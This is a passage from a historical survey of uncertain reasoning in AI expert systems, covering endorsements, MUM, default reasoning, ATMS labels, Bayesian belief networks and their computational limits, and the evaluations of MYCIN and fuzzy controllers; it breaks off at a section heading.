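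- Plan 1: look up an address, write a letter, print an envelope.
- Plan 2: write a letter, attach it to an email, send the email.

The user looks up an address, writes a letter and attaches it to an email. HMMM endorses each possible interpretation as follows:

| Action | Interpretation | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up an address | Starts plan 1 | Fits no other plan | Could be a mistake |
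| Writes a letter | Continues plan 1 | Follows the previous step | Also fits plan 2; could be a mistake |
| Writes a letter | Starts plan 2 | None | Interrupts plan 1; also fits plan 1; could be a mistake |
| Attaches it to an email | Continues plan 2 | Fits no other plan; follows the previous step | Could be a mistake |

When two consecutive actions belong to the same plan, one combining rule erases "could be a mistake" from the first. The email therefore removes this doubt about the letter, if the user is following plan 2. Another rule erases "interrupts plan 1" because the user has now continued with plan 2. This leaves two reasons for plan 2 (the attachment fits no other plan and follows the letter) and two against it (the letter also fits plan 1, and the attachment could be a mistake).

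HMMM ranked the plans by sorting interpretations into likely, neutral and unlikely. Cohen and colleagues suggested that two different reasons in favour might make an interpretation likely, and that any reason against might make it unlikely. Plan 2 meets both conditions. The latest action always carries the label "could be a mistake", so the second condition would make every interpretation unlikely. The criteria were meant to be flexible, but someone would have to find a set that worked.

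The researchers also found it unintuitive to erase a doubt completely, since a second matching action makes a mistake less likely but not impossible. They therefore gave the endorsements numerical weights, so they again needed a way to combine numbers. They also acknowledged that no field had a single correct set of endorsements. A label such as "could be a mistake" was an arbitrary symbol that got its meaning from the combining rules, and a complex field might need dozens of labels and rules.

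### Choosing the next test

Cohen's group then turned from measuring belief to how a program should decide what to do next. Its program MUM, short for Management of Uncertainty in Medicine, dealt with chest and abdominal pain. MUM was designed mainly to ask the right questions and order the right tests in a sensible sequence, and secondarily to reach a correct diagnosis.

MUM described belief in seven levels, from "disconfirmed" through "unknown" to "confirmed". It had no general formula for combining them. An expert wrote a separate function for each disease and each meaningful group of findings. For angina, part of the function was:

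- If an EKG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows signs of poor blood supply, angina is confirmed.
- Otherwise, if exertion brought on the pain and the patient has the risk factors, angina is strongly supported.

Such a function can account for overlap between particular findings, but five findings with seven levels each have 16,807 combinations. One rule can cover many of these combinations, but Cohen and colleagues admitted that the task became confusing when there were many findings.

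MUM also recorded what each test cost and what it could establish. If a cheap test could support a diagnosis and an expensive one could confirm it, MUM did the cheap test first and the expensive one only if the first was positive. This explains why doctors order a stress test before an angiogram, which is expensive, risky and very painful. MUM asked questions in a reasonable order, but it sometimes concentrated on the wrong disease.

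Each new strategy for MUM took a day or two to program, so the group built MU, a general tool for writing such programs. MU let a planner query which tests might confirm angina, or whether a stress test would still matter if the trial treatment worked. The group had considered using decision analysis to choose the tests, but rejected it because it merged cost, time and danger into one measure and required too many numbers.

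### Replacing a number with exceptions

Jon Doyle, of Carnegie-Mellon University, wanted to keep the if-then rules and remove their numbers. His *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction* (1983) discusses a rule for an investment adviser: if the client is in the 50% income bracket and carefully studies market trends, there is evidence (.8) for investing in high technology. Experts readily supply the words of such a rule but resist giving the number, and may give a different one on another day. Doyle thought the number often concealed specific exceptions the expert had not yet spelled out.

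He wrote rules in the form "A without B gives C". The program concludes C if it has concluded everything in A and nothing in B. There are two common ways to fill in B:

- In a default reason, B is the negation of C, so the program concludes C unless it already has the opposite conclusion.
- In a defeasible reason, B is the statement that something has defeated this rule. An engineer can add exceptions later by writing other rules that conclude this statement.

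Suppose an engineer adds an exception for clients who will need their money within a year. The program recommends that a client invest in high technology, is then told that she is about to buy a house, and withdraws the recommendation. The original rule stays in place for everyone else.

This approach also works for Mr Holmes's alarm. The rule would be "if the alarm sounds, conclude there was a burglary, unless there was an earthquake", so news of an earthquake removes the conclusion. In MYCIN's scheme, the same news strengthened it. But the exception either applies or does not, so if a garbled broadcast makes an earthquake only 50% likely, the rule can only keep the conclusion or drop it.

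Doyle conceded that spelling out exceptions takes more work at first than entering a number. He expected the total work to be no greater, because improving a numerical system eventually requires the same analysis of cases.

He also proposed a way to recover degrees of belief from the rules. Conflicting defaults can lead to several acceptable sets of conclusions. Each set gets a weight that halves with every additional sentence in it, and the program scales the weights to add up to 1. The degree of belief in a sentence is the total weight of the sets that contain it.

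Suppose a program has no information about whether a meeting will take place or, if it does, whether it will be in the morning. Defaults in both directions give three sets:

| Conclusions | Number of sentences | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| No meeting | 1 | 1/2 |
| Meeting; in the morning | 2 | 1/4 |
| Meeting; not in the morning | 2 | 1/4 |

The degree of belief in a meeting is 1/2. If the engineer adds the rule that any meeting needs a room, both sets with a meeting gain the sentence "a room is needed", so their weights halve before rescaling. Belief in a meeting falls to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about whether it will happen. Numbers that depend on how many consequences an engineer writes down would be of little use to Bundy's surgeon. Doyle noted that existing programs did not yet compute these numbers, and that he had no complete solution for probabilities that come from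 measurement.

### Fox's words for uncertainty

John Fox, of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, doubted that endorsements were simple enough. Fox (1985), in *Strong & Weak Methods*, quoted Cohen's own warning that the method might "be too cumbersome to be useful", and proposed giving everyday words logical definitions:

- A proposition is possible if nothing known violates a condition necessary for it.
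- It is plausible if it is possible and the arguments for it are stronger than those against.
- It is probable if it is possible, there is evidence for it, and no incompatible proposition is more probable.

The existence of a subatomic particle could be plausible on mathematical grounds before anyone has observed it. Fox also gave rules for changing beliefs. A conclusive finding, such as an ulcer seen through an endoscope, overrides evidence that made some diagnosis only probable. If the program has a conclusive argument for a proposition and compelling evidence against it, the program should report the inconsistency or investigate its source before acting.

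These definitions require a way to tell which of two propositions is "more probable". Fox suggested some ways to do this without numbers, such as preferring direct evidence to indirect, but noted that numerical methods such as likelihood ratios were the best known. A doctor with some direct evidence for each of two diseases would still need a way to compare the two diseases.

Fox's later work kept the reasons but also allowed numbers. *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning*, a 1993 paper by Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson (2013), gives every argument three parts: a conclusion, its grounds, and a sign showing how strongly the grounds support it. The sign can be a word, a symbol or a number. In one example, a patient's age and weight loss provide two arguments for cancer, with strengths of .7 and .5. Combining them gives .85, by the same formula that MYCIN used for positive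 certainty factors.

The formula still requires the arguments to be independent, and Fox and colleagues assumed that they were in this example. But their program keeps the grounds for each argument, so one can check whether two arguments rest on the same fact. An objection to that fact can then defeat every argument that depends on it.

### Labels made of assumptions

Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system, or ATMS, records reasons more systematically. For each conclusion it stores a label, which lists the sets of assumptions that are each enough to establish it. If one fact holds under assumption X and another under assumption Y, anything that follows from both facts holds under the set {X, Y}. The program leaves unnecessary assumptions out of these sets. It also keeps a list of sets that lead to a contradiction, called nogoods, and removes them from the labels.

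The original ATMS could classify a conclusion only as believed, disbelieved or unknown. Liu and Bundy (1994), in *Constructing Probabilistic ATMS Using Extended Incidence Calculus*, described how to calculate a degree of belief by giving probabilities to the assumptions. Their main example uses letters, but the same numbers fit a story about a storm warning that a coastguard has sent to a radio station:

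| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| The station broadcasts the warning | .8 |
| Ann hears any such broadcast | .6 |
| Ann tells the captain what she hears | .7 |
| Bob hears any such broadcast | .75 |
| Bob tells the captain what he hears | .8 |

The assumptions are independent. The label for "the captain has heard the warning" contains two sets, one for the route through Ann and one for the route through Bob. Multiplying the probabilities along each route gives .336 for Ann and .48 for Bob. If a program kept only these two numbers and combined them as independent evidence, it would get .336 + .48 - .161, or about .655.

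This is too high, because both routes depend on the same broadcast. The labels show the shared assumption, so the program can count it once:

.8 × [(.6 × .7) + (.75 × .8) - (.6 × .7 × .75 × .8)] = .614

The .614 is the probability that the captain hears by one of these two routes. He might also hear in some other way, so .614 is a lower limit on the probability that he knows, like a belief value in Dempster-Shafer theory.

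Labels also help with conflicting evidence. Suppose a neighbour, who is reliable with probability .8, reports that Bob did not hear the warning. The station's broadcast, Bob's hearing it and the neighbour's reliability cannot all hold, so this set becomes a nogood. Its probability is .8 × .75 × .8, or .48. The program excludes the cases where all three hold and divides by the remaining .52. Belief that the captain has heard falls from .614 to .366, and belief that the station broadcast the warning falls from .8 to about .62.

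The calculation is closely related to incidence calculus. Five assumptions, each true or false, give 32 possible worlds. The route through Ann works in four of them, whatever happens to Bob, and the route through Bob also works in four. One world belongs to both groups, so the captain hears the warning in seven worlds, whose probabilities add up to .614.

Liu and Bundy proved that this correspondence is general by showing that any ATMS whose assumptions fall into independent groups can be translated into extended incidence calculus. Once the nogoods are removed, the worlds covered by a conclusion's label are exactly the lower bound of its incidence, so both methods give the conclusion the same degree of belief.

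An ATMS needs a designer to list the facts that directly justify each conclusion, whereas extended incidence calculus finds these justifications itself, though slowly. The calculus can also handle dependent assumptions if someone supplies their joint probabilities.

### The 1988 discussion

In 1988, *The Knowledge Engineering Review* invited supporters of the rival methods to respond to a survey by Alessandro Saffiotti, who argued for choosing a method to suit each problem. In *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, Clark, Baldwin and colleagues mostly welcomed this "eclectic" position but disagreed on how to match methods to problems.

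Zadeh recommended fuzzy logic for problems stated in imprecise words, such as rules about "large" and "medium" quantities, and Bayesian methods for precise statements with known probabilities. Dubois and Prade classed both Cohen's endorsements and MYCIN's calculus as "empirical models", as distinct from well-founded theories such as probability.

John Lemmer thought critics applied a double standard to Bayesian methods. They complained that experts had to supply too many probabilities, but Dempster-Shafer theory could need far more numbers. For ten yes-or-no propositions, a joint distribution lists 1,024 probabilities. A full belief function over the same combinations has 2^1,024 values, a number with more than 300 digits. Lemmer accepted that Dempster-Shafer theory was better developed for expressing how certain a probability was, but he knew of no theory of decisions based directly on belief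 functions.

Smets's response included a rule for turning masses into probabilities, to be used only when someone has to decide. The rule divides each mass equally among the possibilities it covers. Suppose a witness's report puts a mass of .6 on "Robert or John is the murderer" and leaves .4 on "Robert, John or Mary". For a bet, Robert and John each get a probability of about .43 and Mary gets .13. Smets acknowledged that the result depends on how the bet divides up the possibilities. Shafer's question about life around Sirius had raised the same difficulty for equal probabilities.

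Cohen objected to the whole debate. Of about 50 papers at a recent workshop on uncertainty, roughly half mentioned no application, and nearly all the others concerned diagnosis. He thought researchers should study how programs act under uncertainty, for example when planning how to fight a forest fire. He also agreed with Saffiotti that his own group had had little success combining endorsements, and explained that endorsements were meant more to guide action than to measure belief.

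The statistician David Spiegelhalter gave the most direct defence of probability. He disagreed that only words can make reasons explicit, because a program can store a number together with its source. New methods represented the relations between propositions as a graph, and a program could treat an uncertain probability as another unknown quantity with its own distribution. He agreed that probability does not cover everything people mean by "uncertainty", and hoped that programs would calculate with numbers and justify their conclusions in words.

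Spiegelhalter's strongest argument was that an expert system handles many similar cases. If it gives each of 100 patients a .8 probability of having a disease, a hospital can check whether about 80 of them have it and use the results to correct the program. The hospital can't test "strongly supported" this way until someone decides how often such a conclusion should be right.

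## Belief networks and the cost of exact probability

The graphs Spiegelhalter had in mind were belief networks, also known as Bayesian networks. A belief network has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects the probability of another. No path along the arrows leads back to where it started. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Together, the graph and the tables determine a complete joint distribution, usually with far fewer numbers than listing it would take.

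### From small tables to a joint distribution

Heckerman gave a network for Mr Holmes's alarm. Arrows run from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from the alarm to each neighbour's call, and from earthquake to the radio newscast. These are its tables:

| Variable | Values of its parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | No parents | .0001 |
| Earthquake | No parents | .0003 |
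| Alarm sounds | No burglary, no earthquake | .01 |
| Alarm sounds | Burglary only | .95 |
| Alarm sounds | Earthquake only | .2 |
| Alarm sounds | Both | .96 |
| Watson calls | Alarm sounding | .8 |
| Watson calls | Alarm silent | .4 |
| Mrs Gibbons calls | Alarm sounding | .4 |
| Mrs Gibbons calls | Alarm silent | .04 |
| Newscast reports earthquake | Earthquake | .9 |
| Newscast reports earthquake | No earthquake | .0002 |

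The probability of any complete combination is the product of one entry from each variable's table. For a burglary with no earthquake, a sounding alarm, calls from both neighbours and no newscast, it is:

.0001 × .9997 × .95 × .8 × .4 × .9998 = .00003

The network therefore needs only twelve numbers to specify a joint distribution over six yes-or-no variables, which normally takes 63. This is possible because each missing arrow represents an independence. Once we know the values of a node's parents, only its descendants, the nodes that can be reached from it by following arrows, can give us more information about it. For example, if Holmes knows whether the alarm is sounding, neither a burglary nor Mrs Gibbons's call changes the probability that Watson calls.

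The reduction in how many numbers are needed grows with the size of the network. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) describes CHILD, a network of 20 variables for diagnosing heart disease in newborn babies. CHILD needed 230 numbers, while a joint distribution over 20 variables would need more than a million even if each variable had only two values. The reduction also depends on the subject, because a network with an arrow between every pair of variables can represent any joint distribution but needs as many numbers as the joint distribution itself.

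### A symptom with ten causes

Each extra yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows in a node's table. If a headache has ten possible causes, its table needs 1,024 rows. One of those rows is for people with exactly the second, fifth and ninth diseases, and no doctor knows how often they have a headache.

The noisy-OR assumption reduces the 1,024 rows to eleven numbers. Each disease has its own chance of producing the symptom, whatever other diseases are present, so the symptom is absent only if every disease that is present fails to produce it. That takes ten numbers. The eleventh is the leak, which Provan (2013), in *Abstraction in Belief Networks*, defined as the probability of the symptom when all the causes in the network are absent. It covers the causes that the network leaves out. The formula is:

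p(symptom absent) = (1 - leak) × (the failure probabilities of the diseases present, multiplied together)

Heckerman's alarm table happens to fit this formula. With neither cause present, the alarm is silent with probability .99. A burglary alone lowers this to .05, so the burglary's failure probability is .05/.99, or about .051. An earthquake alone lowers the probability of silence from .99 to .8, so its failure probability is .8/.99, or about .808. If both occur, the formula gives a probability of silence of .99 × .051 × .808, or about .04, so the alarm sounds with probability .96, as in the table.

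In a noisy-OR without a leak, two causes that would separately produce an effect with probabilities x and y produce it together with probability x + y - xy. MYCIN used the same formula to merge two pieces of evidence for a hypothesis. The noisy-OR applies it to causes and their effect, and assumes that the causes work independently. For example, whatever stops a burglar from setting off the alarm must be unrelated to whatever stops an earthquake from doing so. An expert can often judge whether this assumption holds. It would be wrong for two drugs that are harmless separately but dangerous together, so a network with those drugs would need the full table.

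*Causal Independence for Knowledge Acquisition and Inference* (2013) traces the noisy-OR to work by I. J. Good in 1961. It also describes a related model, the noisy adder, in which each cause contributes an amount to a total.

### Removing one variable at a time

Suppose both neighbours have called and Holmes wants to know the probability of a burglary. He could add up the relevant rows of the joint distribution, but a network of 30 yes-or-no variables would have more than a billion rows. Variable elimination gets the same answer by removing one variable at a time, using only the tables that mention it:

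1. **Newscast.** Holmes has not turned on the radio. The probabilities of "report" and "no report" add up to 1 in either case, so this variable drops out.
2. **Earthquake.** Averaging the alarm's table over the two possibilities, weighted by .0003 and .9997, gives the alarm a probability of .950 if there is a burglary and .0101 if there is not.
3. **Alarm.** Both neighbours call with probability .8 × .4, or .32, if the alarm is sounding, and .4 × .04, or .016, if it is silent. With a burglary, the probability of both calls is .950 × .32 + .050 × .016, or .305. Without one, it is .0101 × .32 + .9899 × .016, or .0191.
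4. **Burglary.** Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives .0001 × .305 for a burglary and .9999 × .0191 for no burglary. The first of these is .0016 of the total.

The calls make a burglary about 16 times as probable as before, but still very unlikely. If the radio then reports an earthquake, that report alone raises the probability of an earthquake from .0003 to .57. Repeating the other steps lowers the probability of a burglary to .0006. The network handles explaining away correctly without any arrow between earthquake and burglary.

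In a chain of 30 variables, elimination never has to handle more than a few variables at once. But the order of removal can matter a great deal. If Holmes did not yet know whether anyone had called, removing the alarm first would create a table linking burglary, earthquake and both calls. *Exact Inference* (Buntine and Myllymäki, 2003) works through the method on a larger network and shows what happens when there are loops.

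### What loops do

Holmes's network has only one route between any two nodes, even if we ignore the direction of the arrows. In the early 1980s, Kim and Pearl showed that a program can update such a network quickly by having each node exchange messages with its neighbours.

This no longer works when evidence can reach a variable by two routes. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988), in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*, used the example of a chest clinic. Smoking can cause lung cancer or bronchitis, and either disease can cause breathlessness. Evidence that a patient is breathless therefore reaches "smoking" through both diseases. A program that treats the two messages as independent counts one symptom twice, much as MYCIN would count one interview about Chernobyl three times.

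Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter solved the problem by grouping variables. In the discussion of their paper, Pearl summarised the method in five steps, which take for granted an initial step of linking parents:

1. Link any two parents that have a child in common, and turn all arrows into plain links. The authors called this "marrying" the parents, and the result is known as the moral graph.
2. Add links until every loop of four or more nodes has a shortcut across it.
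3. Find the cliques, the largest groups in which every node is linked to every other.
4. Arrange the cliques in a tree, so that a variable shared by two cliques also belongs to every clique between them.
5. Treat each clique as one large variable, and pass messages along the tree.

The chest clinic network has eight variables. The four not yet mentioned are tuberculosis, a recent visit to Asia, an X-ray result, and "tuberculosis or lung cancer". The second step adds a link between lung cancer and bronchitis. Yu's *Algorithms on Junction Trees* shows the resulting six cliques, each with at most three variables. Their tables have 40 entries in total, compared with 256 for the joint distribution.

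Two neighbouring cliques in this tree share lung cancer and bronchitis, so the message between them has four numbers, one for each combination of the two diseases being present or absent. Separate messages about each disease would lose the connection between them, just as separate probabilities for A and B are not enough to work out the probability of "A and B".

The geneticist Alun Thomas complained that his field had used very similar calculations on family trees since the 1970s. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter apologised for missing this work.

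Another method breaks the loops by fixing the values of certain variables. In the chest clinic, a program can solve the network once assuming that the patient smokes and once assuming that the patient does not, then take a weighted average of the two results. Suermondt and Cooper (2022) showed in their 1990 paper, *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, that finding the best set of variables to fix is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Fixing ten yes-or-no variables also means solving the network up to 1,024 times.

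### The worst cases

Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in belief networks is itself NP-hard, in a 1987 report that he published as a paper in 1990. A network can encode the problem of whether a collection of short logical sentences can all be true together:

- Each proposition becomes a node with probability 1/2.
- Each sentence becomes a node whose value follows from its propositions.
- A chain of "and" nodes leads to a final node, which is true only if every sentence is true.

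The final node has a probability above 0 exactly when the sentences can all be true together. A method that was fast for every network would therefore solve this NP-complete problem quickly.

An estimate guaranteed to be within 10% of the correct probability would solve the problem just as well, because it would be 0 only if the correct probability was 0. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximation can be NP-hard even if the program is allowed a fixed error, such as .1 in either direction. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) says their result shows that even crude approximations can be intractable in certain contexts.

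Rare evidence is one source of difficulty. A program can estimate probabilities by simulating many nights at Holmes's house and keeping those that match what he has observed. With Heckerman's numbers, the two calls and the newscast occur together on about one night in 41,000. All three coincide with a burglary on only about one night in 70 million, so the program would have to simulate an enormous number of nights to estimate the probability of a burglary this way.

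These theorems show that no method is fast for every network unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. They do not establish that any particular network is difficult. Cooper made this point himself in 1988 and called for research on what networks in real applications are like.

*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) explains more precisely what makes a network difficult. A network's treewidth is the size of the largest clique, minus 1, when the extra links are chosen to keep that clique as small as possible. The chest clinic network has a treewidth of 2. For networks of small treewidth, the time needed to compute exact probabilities grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but it grows exponentially with the treewidth. Kwisthout and colleagues proved that no general method can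 avoid this problem for networks of large treewidth, assuming that a standard NP-complete problem takes exponential time. A method could still exploit another special feature of a particular class of networks.

Engineers commonly limit the number of parents to keep treewidth small, which helps but isn't always enough. In a grid of 30 by 30 nodes with arrows pointing right and down, no node has more than two parents, but the treewidth is at least 30, so the largest clique has more than two billion combinations of values.

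In the 1988 discussion, Max Henrion gave the example of QMR, a medical system that succeeded INTERNIST-1 and covered almost 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. Some findings had as many as 150 possible causes. Marrying the 150 parents of such a finding would create a clique with 2^151 combinations, a number with 46 digits. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter suggested that some of the diseases might be combined into one variable with many values, and agreed that no single method would suit every network.

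The noisy-OR can also help here. *Causal Independence for Knowledge Acquisition and Inference* describes how to replace one large table with a chain of small ones that add the causes one at a time. For ten causes, ten tables of four rows replace one table of 1,024 rows. *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference* and *Exploiting Structure in Weighted Model Counting Approaches to Probabilistic Inference* (2014) use this kind of structure to speed up exact calculations, but it does not remove the loops that arise when diseases share many symptoms.

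The worst-case limits still apply in 2026, and faster computers do not change how quickly the required computation grows. When exact calculation is too slow, a program can use an approximation that often works well but has no general guarantee. In 1988 the mathematician Frank Kelly suggested passing messages repeatedly around the loops, though he acknowledged concerns that the numbers might never settle. *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) uses a form of message passing to learn noisy-OR networks from data.

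### The modularity that remains

Belief networks keep a weaker form of the modularity that builders had wanted from rules. A node's table depends only on its parents. Heckerman and Horvitz pointed out that when an engineer adds or removes a node, only the nodes whose incoming arrows change need new tables.

In their example, Holmes realises that it is April the first and remembers the trick he played on his neighbour a year earlier. The engineer adds a node for April Fools' Day, draws an arrow from it to the neighbour's call, and writes a new table for the call, which may now be a prank. The tables for burglary, earthquake, alarm and newscast stay the same. In a rule-based program, the possibility of a prank could change the correct strength of every rule that combined the call with other evidence.

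Adding a new cause takes more care. If Holmes learns that a power cut can also set off the alarm, the alarm's table grows from four rows to eight. With a noisy-OR, the engineer adds only one number for power cuts, but should also lower the leak probability, which used to account for them.

The engineer must also decide which arrows to add, and forgetting one builds a false assumption of independence into the network. Heckerman argued that people find it much easier to judge where arrows belong than to estimate probabilities. He recommended drawing the whole graph before asking an expert for any numbers.

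### Objections to the numbers and the arrows

Dubois and Prade accepted that belief networks had made expert systems based on certainty factors obsolete, but they had several objections to building networks from expert opinion. One was that every table needs precise numbers, which experts may not have. For instance, a medical network might need the probability of "some other symptom" given "some other disease".

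Peter Cheeseman, a strong supporter of probability, raised a similar concern about MUNIN, a network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders. One node needed 270 numbers, which he thought would take about 3,000 cases to estimate properly. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter replied that the numbers came largely from knowledge of physiology and anatomy. They also proposed representing each uncertain probability by a distribution, which a program could update with data from new patients. Dubois and Prade thought this made matters more complicated.

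They thought it more promising to use ranges, or to vary the doubtful numbers and see how much the answer changes. Suppose Holmes is unsure how often Watson calls when the alarm is silent. Lowering that probability from .4 to .2 raises the probability of a burglary after both calls from .0016 to .0027. If Holmes would make the same decision either way, he does not need the exact number.

Dubois and Prade also objected that a network's builder asks for exactly enough numbers to determine one distribution, so the expert's answers can never contradict each other. PROSPECTOR had the opposite problem, since its experts supplied too many numbers and usually contradicted themselves. A builder can look for hidden contradictions by asking extra questions. For example, Heckerman's tables imply that fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are due to a burglary, so if Holmes thinks about half are, at least one of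 his other numbers must be wrong.

The ban on circles caused a different problem. An expert might say that 90% of students are young and that 20% of young people are students. Drawing an arrow for each statement would create a circle between "student" and "young". Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter suggested treating the statements as information about the joint distribution of the variables. If 10% of the population are students, then 9% are young students and 45% are young. A single arrow from "student" to "young" can represent all this, with the probability of being young set to .9 for students and .4 for everyone else.

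But the two original statements do not determine what proportion of people are students, so the expert has to supply this third number. If it is 5%, the probability of being young is about .19 for everyone else. INFERNO could have left the proportion open and calculated a range. The restriction on circles therefore matters less than the requirement for one complete distribution, which Dubois and Prade had rejected from the start.

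The independence assumptions can be wrong too. The chest clinic network assumes that lung cancer and bronchitis are independent once we know whether the patient smokes. Ian Pratt pointed out that a smoker with lung cancer is more likely to be a heavy smoker, and therefore more likely to have bronchitis. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter agreed, and proposed revising a network when it performed badly, for example by dividing smokers into light and heavy. Unlike the assumptions built into MYCIN's formulas, a network's independence assumptions are visible in the graph, and an engineer can change one without changing the method of calculation.

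### How AI returned to probability

Several people invented belief networks independently. Heckerman cites work by Wright in 1921, Good in 1961 and Rousseau in 1968. But as Henrion, Breese and Horvitz recalled in their 1991 article *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, many AI researchers had lost interest in probabilistic methods, partly because they thought them too hard to compute.

In 1985, researchers held the first workshop on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, in Los Angeles. Its proceedings included Heckerman's new definition of certainty factors and Johnson's result about rival hypotheses. Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability*, published the same year, argued that many objections to probability came from treating it as a frequency, which requires a long series of similar cases. If a probability is instead a measure of belief given the evidence, an expert can supply one even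 with little data.

This did not answer the complaint about computation. Kelly, who opened the discussion of Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's paper in 1988, thought the best argument for probability would be to show that it could be made to work. Their paper did much to show this. Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, published the same year, brought together the theory and methods of belief networks for AI researchers.

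Pearl told the statisticians at that discussion that AI researchers had shunned probability ever since McCarthy and Hayes criticised it in 1969. He quoted Glenn Shafer's remark that probability "is not really about numbers; it is about the structure of reasoning". Shafer agreed that structure was important but did not give up belief functions. He and Prakash Shenoy wrote that the graph mattered more than the numbers or the rules for combining them. Dempster and Russell Almond had been developing a very similar method for calculating with belief functions on networks.

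The people who had built the earlier systems also turned to belief networks. In 1992, Heckerman and Shortliffe made the case for the new method in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. By 1994, Dubois and Prade were calling belief networks the most popular and most widely used model of reasoning under uncertainty.

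## How much the errors mattered in working systems

Programs that broke the laws of probability had been giving advice for more than a decade before belief networks became popular, and some of the advice was good. In their 1986 paper *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, Wise and Henrion (2013) noted that many AI researchers believed the method of handling uncertainty made little difference to a program's conclusions. They could find no experiments that tested this.

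A wrong number can lead a program to recommend the wrong treatment. It can also put the possible diagnoses in the wrong order, which may or may not change the treatment. Even if the order is right, the number can mislead a doctor who reads it as a probability.

### MYCIN against human doctors

*The Problem of Evaluation* reports that experts approved of about 75% of MYCIN's advice on blood infections in each of two early studies. MYCIN's builders could not tell whether this was a good score, because the experts had not reviewed human doctors' advice in the same way. The experts also knew they were assessing a computer, which may have made them stricter.

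*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) avoided both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed drugs for each patient from the same written summary. The researchers added the treatment each patient's own doctors had given. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the ten prescriptions for each case, without knowing who had written them or that one came from a program.

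| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most judges approved, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Patients' own doctors | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, but the best specialist was only two ratings behind. With ten cases, this is good evidence that the program was about as good as the specialists, but not that it was better. MYCIN also covered every treatable infection using few drugs. The patients' own doctors covered them all too, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

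The judges saw only the prescriptions, so the study did not test whether MYCIN's certainty factors were accurate. Yu and colleagues credited the program's success to its detailed, up-to-date medical knowledge and its systematic approach, so that it never left a rare disease out of consideration.

### Why MYCIN could manage with crude numbers

In 1979, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper used the same ten cases to find out how much the exact certainty factors mattered. They rounded the factor on every rule to the nearest value on a coarser scale and ran MYCIN again. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the results:

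| Values left for positive factors | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with different drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, .1, .2 and so on up to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, .2, .4, .6, .8, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, .25, .5, .75, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, .33, .67, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0, .5, 1 | 9 | 3 |

The first two scales were a mild test because they leave .8 and .2, the most common factors for uncertain rules, unchanged. The last scale turns .8 into 1 and .2 into 0. That changed the list of organisms in nine cases, but seven of the ten patients would still have received the same drugs.

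The treatment changed less than the list of organisms because one drug often works against many of them. The structure of MYCIN's rules also limited the errors its formulas could cause. Often only one rule supported a conclusion, so there was nothing to combine. Chains of rules were short and their premises were often certain, so multiplying the numbers along a chain had little effect. The experiment changed only the numbers on the rules and kept the formulas, so it did not show whether correct probability calculations would have led to different drugs.

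Adams had given a similar explanation in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. MYCIN probably succeeded despite the flaws in its theory because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. Adams warned that the same model could not do as well in many other fields.

Small certainty factors caused more trouble even within MYCIN. Two rules with a factor of .1 each combine to .19, which the program ignores because it is below the threshold of .2. Raising each factor to .11 brings the combined factor to .21, which is enough for the program to use it.

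Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules, used many factors in this range. To find a scale that worked with the threshold and the formulas, he had to adjust the factors of various rules. Clancey objected in a 1976 email that adjusting a rule's factor to improve the program's performance violated the principle that each rule was an independent piece of knowledge. Another colleague, Jan Aikins, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the program worse.

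### Why fuzzy controllers worked

Elkan's explanation for the success of fuzzy logic in controlling machines was much like Adams's. He searched more than 1.3 million records of papers and found no expert system in practical use that relied on fuzzy logic as its main method for handling uncertainty, although fuzzy controllers were already working well in many products.

Elkan argued that controllers succeeded because they were much simpler than expert systems. A typical controller had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20. The rules led directly from measurements to actions, so no rule used another rule's conclusion. Engineers also tuned the numbers until the machine performed well. Elkan expected difficulties if controllers grew larger and began to chain their rules.

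Zadeh replied that the success of fuzzy logic was not paradoxical. He attributed it to rules that use words such as "warm" and "slightly", which let engineers take advantage of how little precision many tasks need.

Elkan's search is only modest evidence about expert systems, since companies do not always publish what they use. But his explanation of fuzzy control does not depend on the search, and it is compatible with Zadeh's. Neither explanation requires the minimum to be a correct rule for combining uncertain beliefs. A heating controller can also correct a mistake when it takes its next reading a moment later, while a surgeon may not be able to correct one at all.

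### Measuring the error in the numbers

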